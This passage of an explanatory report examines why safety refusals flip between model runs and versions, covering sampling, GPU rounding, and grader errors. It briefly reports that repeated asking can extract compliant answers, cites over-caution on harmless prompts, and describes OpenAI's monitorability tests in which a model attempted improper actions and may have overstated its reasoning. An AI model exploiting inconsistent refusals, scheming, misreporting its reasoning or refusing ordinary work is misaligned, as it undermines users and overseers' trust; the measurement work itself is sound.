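| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 12–13% |

The last column is the one to compare with churn between versions. The share of prompts that show any change rises with every extra answer. A prompt with p = 0.1 has an 18% chance of showing a change in two answers, 41% in five and 88% in 20. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of AI agents that place medical orders, therefore reports the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which does not depend on the number of runs.

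Larsen's study also reports a *Safety Stability Index*, the share of a prompt's answers that got its most common label, which makes it possible to work out the pairwise figure. The request for harmful instructions described earlier scores 0.45 because 9 of its 20 answers got the most common label. Five answers form ten pairs. A four-to-one split has an index of 0.8 and four disagreeing pairs, and a three-to-two split has an index of 0.6 and six disagreeing pairs. The average index and the flip rate together therefore determine the pairwise rate to within a narrow range.

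These figures count moves between refusal and partial help as flips. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the average 20-answer flip rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. Some of the remaining flips come from the grader.

Refusals were least stable at temperature 1, but the share of fully compliant answers was also lowest there, at 3.0%, so more flips did not mean more harm on average. Larsen suggests that answers at that temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request.

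The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted prompts by keyword and found an average index of 0.57 for the 112 copyright prompts, compared with 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for the 15 prompts about self-harm. Of the copyright prompts, 89% had an index below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for "unstable". The exact percentages are uncertain, because they imply about 132 unstable prompts across the copyright, hacking and misinformation groups, while Larsen's highest overall rate implies only 125. The groups may overlap. The ranking is still plausible, since models have a clearer rule to follow on self-harm than on quoting a song. An evaluator whose test contains many copyright prompts should expect many flips even when the model has not changed, and may want to report them separately from flips on more dangerous requests.

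Larsen also checked how often one answer from Llama matched the majority label. Among five answers generated at the same temperature, agreement with the majority fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. With all 20 answers pooled, it was 92.5%. These figures are slightly high because the answer being checked is itself counted in the majority. Majority agreement is a weak standard for safety, too. If two of five answers to a prompt are unsafe, the majority is safe, and a test that records "safe" counts as correct.

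An unstable refusal is a weakness whether or not anyone updates the model, because a user can ask again. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one fully compliant answer among the 20. In 69% of these combinations, a user would need five or fewer attempts on average to get one.

All four models are small, and Larsen tested no updates. The study measures the random variation that a real regression would have to be distinguished from, using one set of blunt requests with no system prompt.

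### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater's *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* repeats each prompt many times and varies conditions such as sampling temperature. The method is borrowed from engineers, who sometimes run electronics under heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. In a trial on Gemma 3N, the failure rate rose only from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.

The main test, from early 2026, used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N. Its 90 prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and policies, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Broadwater first collected three answers per prompt at temperature zero and scored them much as the benchmark does. For the stress test, Broadwater then collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

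Two models with nearly the same benchmark score came apart:

| Temperature zero | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, 3 answers per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Harmful answers, of 100 per prompt | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Failures to refuse | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Gibberish | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Broadwater attributes the difference to the extra answers, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because three answers per prompt and 100 answers per prompt estimate the same average. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for a failure to refuse and nothing for the rest. With this scoring, the shares in the table give about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. The short test had 270 answers per model, so chance is unlikely to have raised both scores to 0.98. Something else probably differed between the two stages, perhaps the grading.

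The table does show how much a single score can leave out. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is rarely dangerous. When only harmful answers are counted, Gemma failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS's failure rate also fell at higher temperatures, from about 8% to 3% at temperature 0.8, so "stress" did not always cause more failures.

For every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record in the stress test than in the short one. This would happen even if both tests measured the same behaviour. A prompt that fails with probability p = 0.02 has a 94% chance of passing three times in a row and a 13% chance of passing 100 times in a row. Repetition finds rare failures that a short test misses, but counts of perfect prompts are only comparable between tests with the same number of answers per prompt.

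The average failure rates also don't give the number of flips to expect by chance, because they leave out how the probability of failure varies between prompts. Broadwater's design could supply that number, since 100 answers per prompt are plenty to estimate each prompt's probability. An evaluator who wants to compare versions should publish those estimates as well as the average.

### Larger and newer models

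Current production models also refuse inconsistently. As a screening step, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) took prompts that six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused once and repeated each prompt four more times. At least 399 of about 4,500 model-prompt pairs (roughly 9%) produced both refusals and other answers. The repeats covered harmless or controversial prompts and left out clearly harmful ones, so this is mostly evidence about unstable over-caution.

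A model's size is a poor guide to how consistent its answers are. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran six models repeatedly on 16 invented patient cases and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs disagreed on 8.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.7% for a Claude Sonnet model. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite extremes, with 2.5% for Qwen3 4B and 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. Rates also varied by type of decision. Haiku's runs disagreed on 2.2% of decisions about intensive care but 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another, or that a rate from one part of a test applies to the rest.

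Some newer models seem to vary less. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble, 50 times for each amount. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Claude Opus 5 varied about ten times as much as the next most variable model. These results may not carry over to borderline harmful requests, which have nothing like the expected value that a model can calculate for a gamble.

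Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, show how noise mixes with real change across a sequence of commercial updates. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions on academic knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, 50 times each. They compared every pair of versions on each question, for 2,700 comparisons in total. They classed a comparison as a reliable change if the difference was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points, and as practically unchanged if they could rule out a difference that large. They then drew one answer per version at random, as an ordinary test would, and counted the flips.

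Among the 1,868 practically unchanged comparisons, 51 flipped, or 2.7%. Across all 2,700, there were 175 flips from right to wrong:

| What 50 answers per version showed | Right-to-wrong flips |
|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 87 |
| Unclear | 54 |
| Practically unchanged | 26 |
| Reliably better | 8 |

Half of the apparent regressions were real by this standard, and about a fifth were not. In eight comparisons, the new version had become more reliable but got the question wrong by chance. Comparing single answers also missed 115 of the 202 real regressions, of which 105 showed no flip and 10 flipped from wrong to right. These are accuracy results on benchmarks chosen because the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong on them, so the proportions could be quite different on a safety test where nearly every answer is a refusal.

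## Does turning off random sampling solve the problem?

Turning off sampling does not remove all the random variation that can cause false regressions. The refusals of GPT-5.1 Chat and of Larsen's four models still varied at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should always give the same answer to the same prompt. The grader may have caused some of the changes in Larsen's results, but the answers themselves also vary.

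### Why the same calculation gives different results

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In the essay's test, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

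A language model adds up thousands of products for every score it computes. Graphics processors (GPUs) do these additions in parallel, and the software divides the work according to the size of the *batch*, the group of requests it is handling together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, two parts of the chip share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each part handles whole requests and computes a + b + c + d from left to right. The two sums are mathematically equal, but the computed results can differ in their last digits.

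A server processes requests in larger batches when more people are using it, and batch size slightly affects the scores a model gives to possible next tokens.

Researchers disagree about why the order of operations changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the changes to how the chip schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab replies that the operations behind an answer don't normally depend on which thread finishes first. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result every time. If the lab is right, a server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same answers, but customers of a shared service can't control which requests are batched with theirs.

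### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding differences don't change which token ranks first, because the top token leads by a wide margin. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how small the lead has to be for the top token to change. They computed a tiny Qwen2.5 model's (half a billion parameters) next-token scores at 32,640 points in a set of texts, once with each text alone and once in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 points (0.19%). All 62 were among the 1,405 points where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. A gap of 0.05 means probabilities of about 51% and 49% if no other token is likely. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing, which supports Thinking Machines Lab's account.

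One changed token can redirect the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant kernels*, GPU routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

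Longer answers have more chances to diverge. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained their small model on school mathematics and again compared single requests with batches of 32. Only about 0.7% of tokens changed, but 54% of the answers, which averaged 119 tokens, differed somewhere.

Few of these differences change the verdict. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open-weight model, 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. The score stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed the changes. Refusals may change less often than mathematics answers, because the opening words often determine whether the model refuses, and small differences have had few chances to affect the text by then. An exception would be a prompt where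 "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost equally likely as the first word.

### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested how much the equipment matters by running four open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, under greedy decoding on 12 set-ups. The set-ups covered every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the test with three number formats. BF16, the usual choice, and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps many more. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

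| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so the figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three of them. The DeepSeek model also writes long chains of reasoning, which give small differences more room to grow. On the larger MATH500 set, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, yet accuracy varied by only about one point.

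Nobody has found a batch size that avoids the problem. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reported more variation with larger batches, on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical results for batches of 16, 32 and 64.

They also found that the variation can depend on text length. When every text was 512 tokens long, batches of 8, 16 and 32 all gave exactly the same scores as single requests. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores more than half the time. An evaluator who tested only the 512-token texts would conclude that the system was repeatable.

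A new version of a model may arrive together with new hardware or serving software. If the evaluator tests each version on its own set-up, some flips may come from the difference between the set-ups. Running both versions on the same set-up, with the same number format and batch size, rules out that cause.

### Do rounding differences change refusals?

The experiments above counted changes in text or mathematics answers. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four linked studies that counted changed safety labels, all with greedy decoding. Three of the six prompt sets tested safety, using harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and questions that invite social bias. The other three tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. If batching disturbs refusals in particular, labels should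 change more often on the safety prompts than on the others.

Study A collected 31,410 answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, mostly while varying the batch size. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and ability labels in 0.14%. A later manual review found a rate of genuine changes of about 0.16%, so the automatic grader may account for much of the gap between the safety and ability rates. After the grading was partly corrected, 26 changes were towards unsafe answers and 18 towards safe ones, a split that chance could easily produce.

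Study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the gap disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as ability labels. The rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and Kadadekar found no sign that it depended on the type of safety training. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text, with a correlation of 0.91. This correlation is partly inevitable, since a label can hardly change if the text doesn't, but it is useful because an evaluator can count changed texts without a grader. In Study B, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

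Study C tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters. Kadadekar compared five mixes of prompts across 14,250 records and found no overall effect. But the test was weak. It could reliably detect only shifts of at least 4.7 percentage points, about nine times the rate of change in Study A, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases. Of the 31 labels that moved in a clear direction, 28 moved towards unsafe. That split is unlikely to arise by chance if the 31 changes were independent, but in Study B the changes tended towards safe.

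In Study D, Kadadekar tested the cause by taking 55 cases whose labels had changed in Study A and rerunning them on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

| vLLM setting | Cases | Changed texts | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard kernels | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | 55 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that the order of addition caused those 22 changes. Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped once, so the result doesn't mean that batching flips 40% of refusals. The other 33 labels did not change again even with standard kernels, so a flip found in one run may not recur in the next.

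Rounding rarely changes a refusal on these small models. At a rate of 0.16%, it would flip one or two cases in a test of 1,000, far fewer than sampling can. Those flips would still matter if the whole comparison contained only three safe-to-unsafe flips. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models or about servers that spread one model over many GPUs, so the rate for frontier models is unknown.

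### What it costs to make a server repeatable

One remedy is to calculate in FP32, which Yuan and colleagues say doubles both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers still differed between set-ups.

Batch-invariant kernels address the cause directly, but they give up the shortcuts that make GPUs fast. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds on a job that normally takes 26, and an improved version took 42. The developers of SGLang, another popular serving program, built a deterministic mode on this work, which they describe in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that this mode processed 24%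 to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. The slowdown was greater when 11 requests shared a server and only one needed a repeatable answer. Output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415 because all 11 had to use the slow kernels.

In Gond and colleagues' own system, the server generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through this check. In the same 11-request test, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

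Later systems reduce the slowdown further. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt separately, then pad every batch to a standard size with dummy requests so the order of addition never changes. On three large models, this produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold constant only the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. When tuned for the expected traffic, their system takes 4% to 17% longer per token than normal serving, while the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal serving.

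Evaluators should check a batch-invariant mode on their own model before relying on it. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared a model's raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch and how the server split up the work. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, the scores matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches with one set of attention kernels, and in 242 with another. Many of these mismatches would be too small to change a token. Qin and colleagues also built a server with a formal proof that its scores do not depend on the batch or how the work is split, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

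Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained the model to favor its top token more strongly. This cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 2.9 points. It could not remove the flips altogether. The method also has little use in a safety comparison, because the extra training creates another version that would need its own test.

### Why a perfectly repeatable answer is not enough

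Removing numerical nondeterminism makes each version give the same greedy answer to a case every time, but the evaluator still gets only one answer per case from each version. Most users receive sampled answers, and the greedy answer is a poor guide to how often those are unsafe.

Take a dangerous request where the opening word settles the outcome. "Sorry" leads to a refusal and "Sure" to an unsafe answer, and users receive answers sampled at temperature 1. Here are two hypothetical updates:

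| | Chance of "Sure", old | Chance of "Sure", new | Greedy verdict | Unsafe answers per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 49% | 51% | Safe, then unsafe | 490, then 510 |
| Update B | 2% | 45% | Safe both times | 20, then 450 |

Testing with greedy decoding shows a regression for Update A, which hardly changed the risk to users, but not for Update B, which multiplied that risk by more than 20.

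Update A moves the gap between the two scores by only 0.08, which is about as much as rounding alone typically moved the gap in the small Qwen model in BF16. Almost any update will therefore reverse some near-ties, even if it doesn't change the model's general behaviour. This helps explain the flips that Dutta and colleagues found in compressed models with unchanged accuracy.

Repeatability can make such a flip more misleading. In the case of Update A, on a deterministic server, the old version would refuse in 100 out of 100 runs and the new one would give an unsafe answer in 100 out of 100. If the answers were sampled, this would be overwhelming evidence of a real reversal, but greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so the runs after the first add no information.

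The greedy answer may not match what most users see. If a model opens with "Sorry" 40% of the time, "Sure" 35% and "Here" 25%, greedy decoding always picks "Sorry" and the test records a refusal. If the other two openings both lead to compliance, 60% of sampled answers are unsafe.

Rounding also affects sampled answers, but less abruptly. Fu and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times alongside different requests and tracked the probability of each token. The probabilities moved noticeably when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The formula for the probabilities explains why. With two tokens whose scores differ by g, the first has probability

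P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

and a small change in g changes P by about P(1 − P) times as much. A shift of 0.08 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by two percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by less than a tenth of a point. Greedy decoding can turn the two-point shift into a complete change of verdict. Under sampling it stays a two-point shift, which is small beside the randomness of the draw itself.

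Averaging over many sampled answers reduces random variation, but there is nothing to average when every rerun returns the same text. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem in BF16, the DeepSeek model's average accuracy varied by 0.37 points across six set-ups, compared with 9.15 points for single greedy answers across 12 set-ups. They recommend repeated sampling with error bars when resources allow, and FP32 when relying on one greedy answer.

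### What a shared seed can and cannot do

Some evaluators keep sampling on but give both versions the same seed, hoping that any remaining difference comes from the update. This helps at first. To choose a token, the software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and go down the list of tokens, adding up their probabilities until the total passes that number. Suppose "Sorry" is first on the list, with a probability of 70% in the old version and 60% in the new, and "Sure" is the only other option. If both versions use the same random number, their first tokens differ only when it falls between 0.60 and 0.70, which happens 10% of the time. With separate random numbers, they would differ 46% of the time.

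The benefit of using the same seed fades once the answers diverge. After one version has written "Sorry" and the other "Sure", they use the next random number to pick from unrelated sets of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues guarantee the same answer for the same seed only if the model's parameters, hardware and software all stay the same, and an update changes the parameters.

Shared seeds can also make the same-version baseline misleading. If an evaluator runs the old version twice with one seed on a deterministic server, no verdict will change, and the chance floor will appear to be zero. Every flip between the old and new versions would then look like a genuine reversal. The two baseline runs need different seeds because the subtraction in the previous section assumes independent answers.

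Seeds are more useful as a record of how answers were sampled. If an evaluator samples 20 answers per case on a deterministic server, each with its own seed, and publishes the seeds, others with the same set-up can reproduce all 20. The answers also give an estimate of how often the version is unsafe on each case.

Guaranteeing repeatable answers requires control of the server, which customers of the leading commercial models don't have. Google doesn't guarantee that a fixed seed will repeat an answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 don't let evaluators set the temperature, so evaluators can't turn off random sampling on those two models and have to estimate the probability of an unsafe answer from repeated samples.

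## How many apparent reversals come from the grader?

A grader can give different labels to identical answers. Larsen found such cases among prompts to which a model gave five identical greedy answers, where any difference in labels must come from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The grader gave mixed labels to the answers for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Graders can create false reversals in three ways. A grader may label the same text differently on different runs. It may consistently mislabel a particular style of answer. Or its developer may update it between the tests of the old and new models. Repeating the grading reveals inconsistent labels, but not consistent errors or a change of grader.

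### Random grading errors

Suppose both versions answer all 1,000 cases safely, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time. The chance of a false safe-to-unsafe flip is again p(1 − p), with p now standing for the 1% false-alarm rate, so the expected number is

1,000 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 9.9

About ten cases appear to have become unsafe, and another ten appear to have improved. The number of false regressions would usually be between 4 and 16. If the update had also made five cases truly unsafe, the false regressions would outnumber the real ones by about two to one.

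Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, measured this noise by having several language models grade 600 stored answers three times each at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent labels to 0.5% of the answers, and DeepSeek-Chat to 4.8%. When three labels split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so two gradings would differ on about 0.3% of answers with GPT-4o-mini and 3.2% with DeepSeek-Chat. In a test of 1,000 cases, that is about 3 and 32 flips, respectively. Half of the 600 answers were harmful responses to jailbreaks, so a test that draws mostly plain refusals may have different rates.

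Grading noise also depends on which model wrote the answers. Across all temperatures, Larsen's grader gave different grades to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 answers. An evaluator should therefore measure the noise on answers from both the old and new versions.

At temperature zero, 81 of Qwen 2.5's 876 prompts flipped, and the grader caused at least nine of those flips. It probably caused more, because this check can catch them only when all five answers to a prompt are identical. If the grader was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would have flipped about 50 by itself. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine cases, and prompts with identical answers may not be typical. Larsen left the grader at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

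Judgements of general quality can be even noisier. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models grade the same answers from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, three times. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 0.51.

### When a new way of refusing looks unsafe

The same-version baseline includes random grading errors if the evaluator grades each run separately, but it doesn't detect consistent ones. Suppose the old version refuses with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and the new one with "That could get someone killed, so let's talk about something else." A grader that searches for standard refusal phrases will label the old answer safe and the new one unsafe every time. Because each version's label stays the same across runs, subtracting the baselines doesn't reduce the difference between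 versions, and the grading error looks like a real reversal.

Kadadekar's work on batching shows how common such errors can be. Kadadekar reviewed by hand 63 of the label changes that the automatic scorer flagged in the first of the four studies. Only 17 (27%) were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer labelled differently.

One person did the review, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. With only 63 candidates, sampling error alone gives the share a range of about 18% to 39%. The share may also differ for a model update, because changing the batch size leaves most answers unchanged, whereas retraining can change the wording of nearly every refusal and can also cause more real reversals. The larger study of 15 models assigned labels using text patterns and had no comparable review, so its flip rates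 may be too high as well.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of wording by changing stored refusals only by adding a fixed sentence. When that sentence announced that the requested information would follow, a keyword grader labelled as unsafe all 287 refusals it had previously passed. The language-model graders did much better, as none of the three sentences added to refusals changed more than 2.3% of any such grader's correct labels, which is close to the noise for several of these graders. Zhou and colleagues also found that some graders passed harmful answers when harmless-sounding text accompanied them.

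The same change of style can cause opposite errors in different graders. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in other styles while keeping their meaning. With one style, the share of unsafe answers that the HarmBench grader missed rose by 24 percentage points, while the share of safe answers that Llama Guard flagged rose by 6 points. An update that changes how a model writes could therefore hide a real regression or create a false one, depending on the grader.

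### When the grader changes between tests

Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, grade the same 35,005 answers as refusal, partial help or full compliance. They agreed on 89.1%. That sounds high, but most of the answers were refusals, so two graders would often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

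The graders would have agreed on 71.2% of answers by chance, given how often each used each label. Kappa is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62, or 62% of the possible improvement over chance.

Larsen's counts also show what would happen if an evaluator used Llama to grade the old version and Claude to grade the new one, and the answers had not changed at all:

| | Partial help counts as safe | Partial help counts as unsafe |
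|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, graded by Llama 70B | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Unsafe answers, graded by Claude | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Safe-to-unsafe flips per 1,000 | 43 | 72 |
| Unsafe-to-safe flips per 1,000 | 15 | 6 |

The new version would seem clearly worse under either rule. Larsen also kept only the answers on which both graders agreed, which reduced the share of prompts that flipped from 26.8% to 17.5%. As Larsen points out, that drop does not measure grading noise. The filter keeps any errors both graders share, and it removes borderline answers on which the model's behavior may really have varied.

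Graders can disagree on individual cases even when their averages match. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o as graders on 250 answers. The two models rated nearly the same number of answers unsafe but disagreed on 12 of the 250 (kappa of 0.67).

The evaluator also has to keep the grader's instructions the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) graded six models' answers with one Claude Sonnet model and 12 versions of the grading prompt. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the grading prompt. Even among prompts that differed only in surface wording, the rate for a typical model varied by about 11 percentage points.

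The clearest evidence on updated graders comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which compared five pairs of older and newer grading models on 977 Brazilian school essays. In every pair, the average score shifted by more than chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale, so a school that switched graders would have seen scores fall sharply even though the writing had not changed.

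Sunkavalli suggests regrading a fixed set of *anchor* essays whenever the grader might have changed. Twenty anchors were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest took about 100. Safety tests will often need more, because a yes-or-no label carries less information than a score. If a grader's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 3%, it would still label all 20 safe anchors correctly 54% of the time.

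A *system card* is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time.

### A measured drop that OpenAI blamed on grading

A single test sometimes uses two graders with different standards. OpenAI measures *monitorability*, which is how well one model, the monitor, can detect another's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. The monitor flags anything suspicious, a separate grader judges the behaviour or final answer, and OpenAI checks whether the two agree.

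OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the new model scored well below GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests. In one group, the whole drop came from the Anti-Scheming test. After reading samples of the errors, OpenAI concluded that much of this drop may have come from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader. The monitor often flagged conduct that was suspicious in general but was not the specific failure the grader checked for. In other samples, the model attempted something improper and then admitted it, which the grader counted as misconduct but the monitor did not flag.

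The other group, called Memory, tests whether a hint influences the model. The model's reasoning often referred to the hint and seemed to use it, so the monitor flagged the reasoning. The grader detected no effect on the final answer and recorded a false alarm. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had overstated its use of the hint. It said it would leave Anti-Scheming and Memory out of future system cards until it had fixed them. The card came out in March 2026, and OpenAI updated this section of the card on April 24.

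The explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI does not say how many samples it read, or whether it reviewed GPT-5 Thinking's errors the same way. A mismatch that affected both models equally would lower both scores, so OpenAI would need to show why it affected the new model more. The new model also wrote much shorter reasoning on these two tests, and OpenAI found that shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, so part of the drop could be real. Reading both models' errors without knowing which model produced them would help settle the question.

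### Correcting the average

If an evaluator knows how often the grader makes mistakes, a standard formula can correct the measured unsafe rate. *Sensitivity* (s) is the chance that the grader labels an unsafe answer unsafe, and *specificity* (c) is the chance that it labels a safe answer safe. If θ is the true share of unsafe answers, the measured share u is on average

u = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

because the grader catches a fraction s of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a fraction 1 − c of the safe ones. Solving for θ gives

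θ = (u + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the measured rate is 2%, the corrected rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 1.1%. Nearly half of the measured rate comes from false alarms.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders and add a confidence interval. The evaluator estimates s and c from a *calibration set* of answers that people have also labelled, so those estimates are uncertain too. Before some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

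[u(1 − u)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/n_safe + θ² s(1 − s)/n_unsafe] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of test answers, and n_safe and n_unsafe are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers in the calibration set.

If the test has 1,000 answers, and people have labelled 200 safe answers and 50 unsafe ones to estimate the error rates above, the 95% interval for the true unsafe rate runs from 0% to 2.9%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 safe calibration answers, because a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate when unsafe answers are rare. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that would put about 15 safe answers in the calibration set for every unsafe one in this example. In their simulations, which used a less accurate grader, intervals based on raw labels almost always missed the true rate, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

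The formula does not work on a single label, because u is then either 0 or 1 and the "true rate" comes out as −1% or 111%. In the example, about half of the answers with an unsafe label really are unsafe, but the calculation can't identify which ones, so someone has to read them.

### Why both versions need their own calibration

Lee and colleagues assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly safe or unsafe. A change in how the model phrases its refusals can break that assumption. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe under both versions and the grader's sensitivity is 90%, but its specificity falls from 99% on the old version's refusals to 95% on the new version's.

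| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Measured rate | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 1.0% | 1.0% |

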